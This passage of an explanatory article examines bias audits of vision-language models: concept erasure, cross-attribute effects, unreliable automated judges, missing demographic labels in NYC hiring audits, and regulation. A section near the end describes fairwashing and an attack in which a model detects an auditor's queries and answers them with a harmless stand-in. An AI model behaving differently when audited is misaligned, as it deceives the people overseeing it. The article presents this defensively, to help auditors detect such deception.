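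If two groups have the same average embedding, every weighted sum of the embedding's numbers also has the same average in both. A linear probe trained to minimise its error then does no better than one that ignores the embedding. This guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit, and it doesn't cover other kinds of probe. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for all women, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. Both groups average zero, so the linear probe fails, but a probe that squares the number can identify everyone's gender.

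He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image encoders, including CLIP's. They measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the data used for fitting, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On images of new people, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 for the four encoders, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who used only a linear probe would have concluded that the edit had worked.

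### Attributes that remain recoverable within a class

Removing an attribute overall can leave it recoverable among people in the same class. Suppose 80% of the men in a collection are doctors and 20% are nurses, while the figures for women are reversed. A model gives each photograph a score that is 1 for doctors and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender. Men then average 0.8 and women 0.2, so the score reveals something about gender even though it treats male and female doctors identically. Linear erasure has to make the two averages equal, and can do so by using gender information elsewhere in the embedding to shift the scores:

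| | Doctors | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Women, before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Men, after | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Women, after | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The overall averages now match, but the score separates male doctors from female doctors. It also distinguishes doctors from nurses less reliably, because male doctors and female nurses are only 0.4 apart instead of 1.

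He and colleagues prove that linear erasure can't avoid this conflict. If the attribute and the class are associated, the average embeddings of the two groups must differ within at least one class after the edit, unless the edit also erases the linear information about the class.

One test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The class was collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. Testing all patients together didn't reveal this, because the best probe scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved by guessing from the diagnosis alone.

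Most of this leakage probably comes from the limits of linear methods rather than the conflict in the proof, though that conflict is real. A linear probe scored only 0.606 among patients with the same diagnosis. For CLIP on CelebA, the equivalent score was 0.579 for a linear probe and 0.900 for the best probe. An auditor would gain more by switching to a nonlinear probe than by only starting to test within classes.

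The choice of what to erase has a clearer effect on accuracy. LEACE lowered a linear probe's score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removes only the differences between groups within each class lowered it to 0.865, with almost the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. On CelebA, the variant helped mainly when the attribute and the class were strongly associated, and its average advantage was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests.

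Removing gender within each occupation is the more sensible goal for a classifier that separates doctors from nurses, because male and female doctors should get the same scores. A search for "a smart person" has no such classes, so the overall gender balance matters there.

### Other protected attributes

Reducing one bias can increase another. Hamidieh and colleagues reported this for DebiasCLIP, and Gerych and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. When they used BendVLM to reduce gender bias, the KL divergence for race rose from 0.606 to 0.837.

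Reducing one bias can also reduce another. Berg and colleagues' learned prompt, trained only to reduce gender bias, also lowered MaxSkew for race by 40%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that reducing one bias in language models sometimes reduced other biases and sometimes worsened them. The largest improvement and the largest deterioration were both for religion, but the test has few questions about religion, so chance may exaggerate them.

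Since nobody can predict the direction, the auditor should measure every attribute that has labels, including combinations such as gender with skin tone. Targeting several attributes at once may weaken the effect on each. Zhang and colleagues reduced age MaxSkew from 0.657 to 0.608 with an edit trained for age alone, but only to 0.649 with one trained for gender, age and race together.

### The cost in accuracy

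The accuracy test should include tasks that don't involve people. Han and colleagues first applied their balancing reward to every query, which lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%. They then applied it only when a query's best match was about as similar to descriptions of protected groups as to the query. This restored accuracy to 70.4% and reduced skew by almost the same amount. The test should also include requests that name a group, such as "a female surgeon".

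When accuracy falls after an edit, the model may have lost a shortcut rather than useful information. This distinction is especially important for medical images, because age and sex can affect both who gets a disease and what a healthy body looks like.

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from embeddings of chest X-rays. They measured how often a classifier labelled patients with a disease as healthy, and compared this rate in each age group with the rate in the largest group. For patients under 40, the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on X-rays. The area under the ROC curve fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

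The improvement did not extend to every group. With BiomedCLIP, the classifier had originally missed disease slightly less often in patients aged 80 or over than in the largest group, but after erasure it missed disease 3.5 points more often. The gap between Black and White patients roughly halved, but this could have been due to chance. The edit had not removed the attributes either, since a small neural network could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's edited embeddings with a score of 0.994. Narrower gaps and successful erasure are separate results, so an auditor should report both, along with each group's error rate.

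Sharma developed a test for whether erasure removes real signs of disease. Erasing age and sex lowered performance in all 12 combinations of dataset, disease and image model, by up to 0.09 for glaucoma, an eye disease. The models might have treated older-looking eyes as diseased, or glaucoma might change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing. To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age, retrained the classifier on the pairs, and erased age and sex again. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis in the paired data, so erasure should not lower performance if the model had only used age as a shortcut, but it still should if the disease resembles ageing.

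After subtracting the loss from erasing shuffled ages and sexes, the remaining loss never exceeded 0.005, the smallest amount the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the models had used shortcuts in every case. For the smallest glaucoma dataset, the evidence comes from 79 pairs matched only for age.

Sharma detected a loss of real clinical signal only after creating it artificially, by making the embeddings of diseased patients resemble those of older patients. With the larger of two such changes, erasure reduced performance by 0.024 more than the shuffled control did on chest X-rays, and by 0.007 more on photographs of the retina. The retinal figure is small because the classifier could recover much of the lost information from related parts of the embedding, so the test could miss a modest loss of real signal.

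A model that passes these tests can fail them after retraining. Sharma retrained part of one model on the small glaucoma dataset. Its overall performance stayed about the same, but among healthy eyes, the correlation between age and the model's glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An auditor should repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the model.

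## What a descriptor-based audit can establish and what it cannot

People who rely on an audit, such as a company buying a photo search tool or a regulator that has received a complaint about one, usually can't repeat it, so they must decide how much its findings prove. Showing that a bias exists takes much less evidence than ruling one out. If a model matches "criminal" to one group's faces far more closely than to another's, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the auditor has found a bias in that model on that kind of picture. An auditor who tests 374 words and finds no large differences has learned only about those words and the pictures tested.

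### Biases that the vocabulary leaves out

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the relevant concept is missing from the list. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays. One model learned to rely on a hospital tag that they had added to the training images of the youngest patients. They then used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on concepts the user has chosen. TCAV distinguished this model from a normal one when the tag was among the concepts, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the two when only the ordinary medical concepts were included. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, TCAV had trouble detecting it even with the right concept on the list.

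Gender may be easier to detect than a hospital tag because it correlates with many words. An auditor who forgot to include "woman" might still notice the bias through a descriptor such as "a blouse". Fewer words correlate with a small religious group, so a gap in the vocabulary is more likely to hide a bias against it.

Vocabularies also reflect the culture of whoever writes them, as GPT-3's descriptors for weddings did. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators represent religion internally. One of its prompts for a Muslim man was "a man wearing a hijab", although a hijab is normally a woman's headscarf. The generators' internal activations separated this prompt perfectly from "a man". The models evidently respond to the phrase, but that doesn't make it a good description of Muslim men. Someone who knows the group has to read the list, because an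 inaccurate descriptor can still score highly.

The best way to cover words that nobody thought to list is to sample some from users' own queries. Suppose an auditor draws 300 queries at random from a photo search's records and finds none with a skew above an agreed limit. If 1% of all queries exceeded the limit, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of queries exceed it. A rare query could still do serious harm, so the auditor also needs a fixed list of the most harmful queries.

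### When a model judges the pictures

Many audits of CLIP are circular because they use CLIP's own scores. This is not a problem when the audit is testing the scores themselves. If a search ranks photographs by their similarity to "criminal", a higher ranking for one group is the bias, whatever the photographs show. The circularity is a problem when the auditor uses a score as evidence of what a picture shows, because a high score for an object doesn't establish that the object is visible.

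Gaintseva and colleagues measured how much an unreliable judge can distort a result. Their method, EquiSteer, adjusts an image generator so that a prompt such as "A photo of a nurse" produces a more balanced mix of people. For each attribute, they took about 1,600 pictures from each of two generators, SDXL and SANA, half made with the adjustment. GPT-4o and CLIP, which served here only as a judge, then labelled the same pictures. The team measured bias as the average difference between each group's share of the pictures and an equal share.

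| Attribute and generator | Pictures on which CLIP and GPT-4o agreed | Reduction in bias, CLIP's labels | Reduction in bias, GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, SDXL | 98.4% | 40% | 41% |
| Gender, SANA | 99.7% | 69% | 70% |
| Race, SDXL | 59.5% | 35% | 65% |
| Race, SANA | 45.7% | 41% | 59% |
| Age, SDXL | 71.7% | 41% | 72% |
| Age, SANA | 73.1% | 76% | 74% |
| Build, SDXL | 54.1% | 39% | 62% |
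| Build, SANA | 56.0% | 27% | 43% |

CLIP classified gender well but did poorly on everything else. Among people GPT-4o labelled White, CLIP agreed for only 26% in SDXL's images and 5% in SANA's, often labelling the others Latino or Asian. Hamidieh and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness with the label "white" in OpenAI's 2021 audit.

An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose 80 of a generator's 100 pictures show White people and 5 show people from each of four other groups. The average difference from an equal share of 20 is 24 percentage points. A judge that recognises a quarter of the White people, and labels half of the rest Latino and half Asian, counts 20 White, 35 Latino, 35 Asian and 5 from each of the other two groups, which gives 12 points. Now suppose an edit makes all five groups equal. The same judge counts 5 White, 27.5 Latino, 27.5 Asian and 20 from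 each of the other two, which gives 6 points. The edit removes all the bias, but the judge's labels show a reduction of only 50%.

Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that CLIP's labels give a conservative estimate of the improvement. This holds for most of their results but not for age on SANA, so an auditor shouldn't assume that inaccurate labels always underestimate the improvement.

GPT-4o can also be wrong, so the team checked its labels against those of two people who labelled 600 pictures for gender, race and glasses. On race, GPT-4o agreed with one person on 95% of the pictures and with the other on 83% to 86%, while the two people agreed with each other on about 80%. This is good evidence that CLIP was wrong about race. Nobody checked GPT-4o's labels for age and build against human ones, so it is less certain which model was wrong about those.

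An imperfect judge can be useful if the auditor knows its error rates. In the example, the judge labels a quarter of White people as White and never gives that label to anyone else, so a count of 5 means there are 20. The auditor could get these rates by having people label a few hundred pictures. The sample should include pictures from before and after the edit, because an edit can change how easy people are to classify.

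### Groups that onlookers assign

If two people disagree about race in one picture out of five, some of the labels in any audit that relies on perceived race are arbitrary. Random labelling errors tend to make bias look smaller. Suppose a model's outcomes differ by 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size, and 20% of each group has the other group's label. The measured difference is then only 6 points, because each labelled group contains members of both. Errors that follow stereotypes can also create a false difference, for example if annotators guess gender from the same clothes that the model responds to.

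Some people get no label at all. GPT-4o could mark a picture as uncertain, and as a result the comparison for race omits about a fifth of the pictures. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined how much such omissions could matter in hiring. They collected 116 audits published under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. For each group, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that the missing data would allow:

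lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women, it is 0.8 on the known data. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 times the men's. US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

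In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor can calculate the same kind of limits for photographs with uncertain labels.

Small groups often disappear from the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows auditors to leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that this often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants. Image audits can exclude people even earlier, since FairFace's seven racial groups include no Indigenous category. With 30 photographs of a group, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about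 18 percentage points. Publishing that result with its margin is better than omitting the group, because readers can then see that the auditor doesn't know how well the model works for it.

### What the auditor can reach

The methods in the earlier sections need different amounts of access to the model.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers about altered photographs | The model's answers |
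| Scoring descriptors against photographs | Similarity scores, or the embeddings to compute them |
| Reading a concept bottleneck | Its concept scores and final weights |
| Deleting features with a sparse autoencoder | Embeddings or inner activations, and a way to replace them |
| Switching off attention heads | The weights, or full control over a running copy |

Companies that sell closed generative models usually let outsiders see only the models' answers. Researchers have audited GPT-5 and Gemini using those answers, and their results are good evidence of unequal treatment, though a refusal can hide a bias. But if a developer claims to have deleted a "female" feature, an outsider can't confirm it from answers alone.

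Testing an open model in place of a private one is a poor substitute, because useful descriptions and the roles of attention heads differ between models. It is better for the developer to run the auditor's tests on the private model and share the results, which keeps the weights private. The auditor should also send some of the same pictures through the public product to check that the developer tested the model it sells.

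### From the encoder to the product

An auditor with full access to an encoder may still learn little about a product that contains it. Ramos and colleagues found no consistent link between an encoder's bias and the bias of models built on it. What a generative model's inner layers encode can also differ from what its answers show.

How much a method reduces bias can also depend on how people prompt the model. On SANA, EquiSteer reduced the gender gap by about 79% for prompts like "A photo of a nurse", but by only 48% for complex prompts, such as those with several people in one scene.

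Hiring audits have a similar problem. Local Law 144 allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. According to Gerchick and colleagues, an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Employers also choose different cut-off scores, but the law's measure for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for women is one third.

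Photo searches can fail in the same way. A balanced top 1,000 doesn't guarantee a balanced first page, which is all many users look at. The auditor should therefore test the finished product with its real settings and typical requests, and use the encoder's results to look for causes.

### Whether people notice a bias they are not looking for

Readable explanations help only if readers spot the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted cue. The researchers told one group about the possible cues and left the other uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for the flawed models:

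| Explanation shown | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Important parts of the picture highlighted | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores from TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had concept scores and knew what to look for clearly rejected the flawed models. Uninformed participants with concept scores gave the flawed models a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a median of 4, so the concept scores may have raised some doubts.

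The cues in this study were unrelated to social bias. An auditor checking for gender bias resembles the informed group in already knowing to look for words such as "woman", but is closer to the uninformed group when the model relies on an unexpected proxy. Stereotypes may be even harder to notice than planted cues because they can seem like good reasons. For example, a reader might not question "a nurse" as evidence that someone is caring for a patient.

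A direct test could adapt the design of *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). Participants in that study see example pictures for each concept and mark which characteristics affect a network's decisions about two kinds of imaginary animal. Researchers could replace the animals with people at work, plant a gendered cue, and count how many participants find it.

The length of the explanation would also matter. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts. One prediction in Tong and colleagues' bottleneck used 332 concepts, and few people would read that many for a single picture.

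### Explanations arranged to look fair

A developer may have reasons to make a biased model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this with a program that searches many short lists of rules for one that closely imitates an unfair model's decisions but scores better on a chosen measure of fairness. The developer can then present these rules as an explanation of the model. This works because several simple sets of rules can imitate the same model almost equally well, so the developer can choose the one that looks fairest.

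Controlling the vocabulary is even easier. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes software that explains a decision by finding changes that would have reversed it, and lets the user choose which features the explanation may mention. If the user excludes gender and race, the software will never report discrimination by either. A developer could do the same with descriptors by leaving out "a necktie" and "a blouse". Explanations can also mislead without any intent to deceive. After Enouen and Galhotra's ordinary retraining, the classifier's main reasons no longer mentioned gender, but it still did badly on the worst group.

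A more elaborate deception switches models during the audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that detects an auditor's queries because they look different from ordinary data, then answers them with a harmless model. Under this attack, two common explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, consistently gave explanations that looked fair while the real model discriminated. An auditor who used only well-known photographs from FairFace would be easy to detect.

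These demonstrations show that such deception is possible, but they don't establish that it is common, and none of them involved a vision-language model. A concept bottleneck is harder to misrepresent if it makes the actual decisions, because its weights help determine each decision rather than explain it afterwards. Even then, concept leakage can cause a score to encode gender when its name seems unrelated to gender.

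To make deception harder, the auditor should choose the words and photographs, keep them secret until the test, and compare the results with decisions the product has already made. According to the survey, seeing a model's predictions is not enough to prevent fairwashing if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### What bias-audit laws ask for

Descriptor-based methods mostly offer explanations for the outcomes that bias-audit laws are mostly concerned with. Local Law 144 requires selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and race, but sets no pass mark. A list of stereotyped descriptors would not meet this requirement, though it might help explain a low ratio. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective"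 in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency has since become generally more aggressive, and in November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The broader EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more developers and users process sensitive personal data for this purpose when strictly necessary. This could give auditors the group labels they need, and descriptors could help them trace a disparity to a proxy. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new permission creates no duty to look for bias, and that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027.
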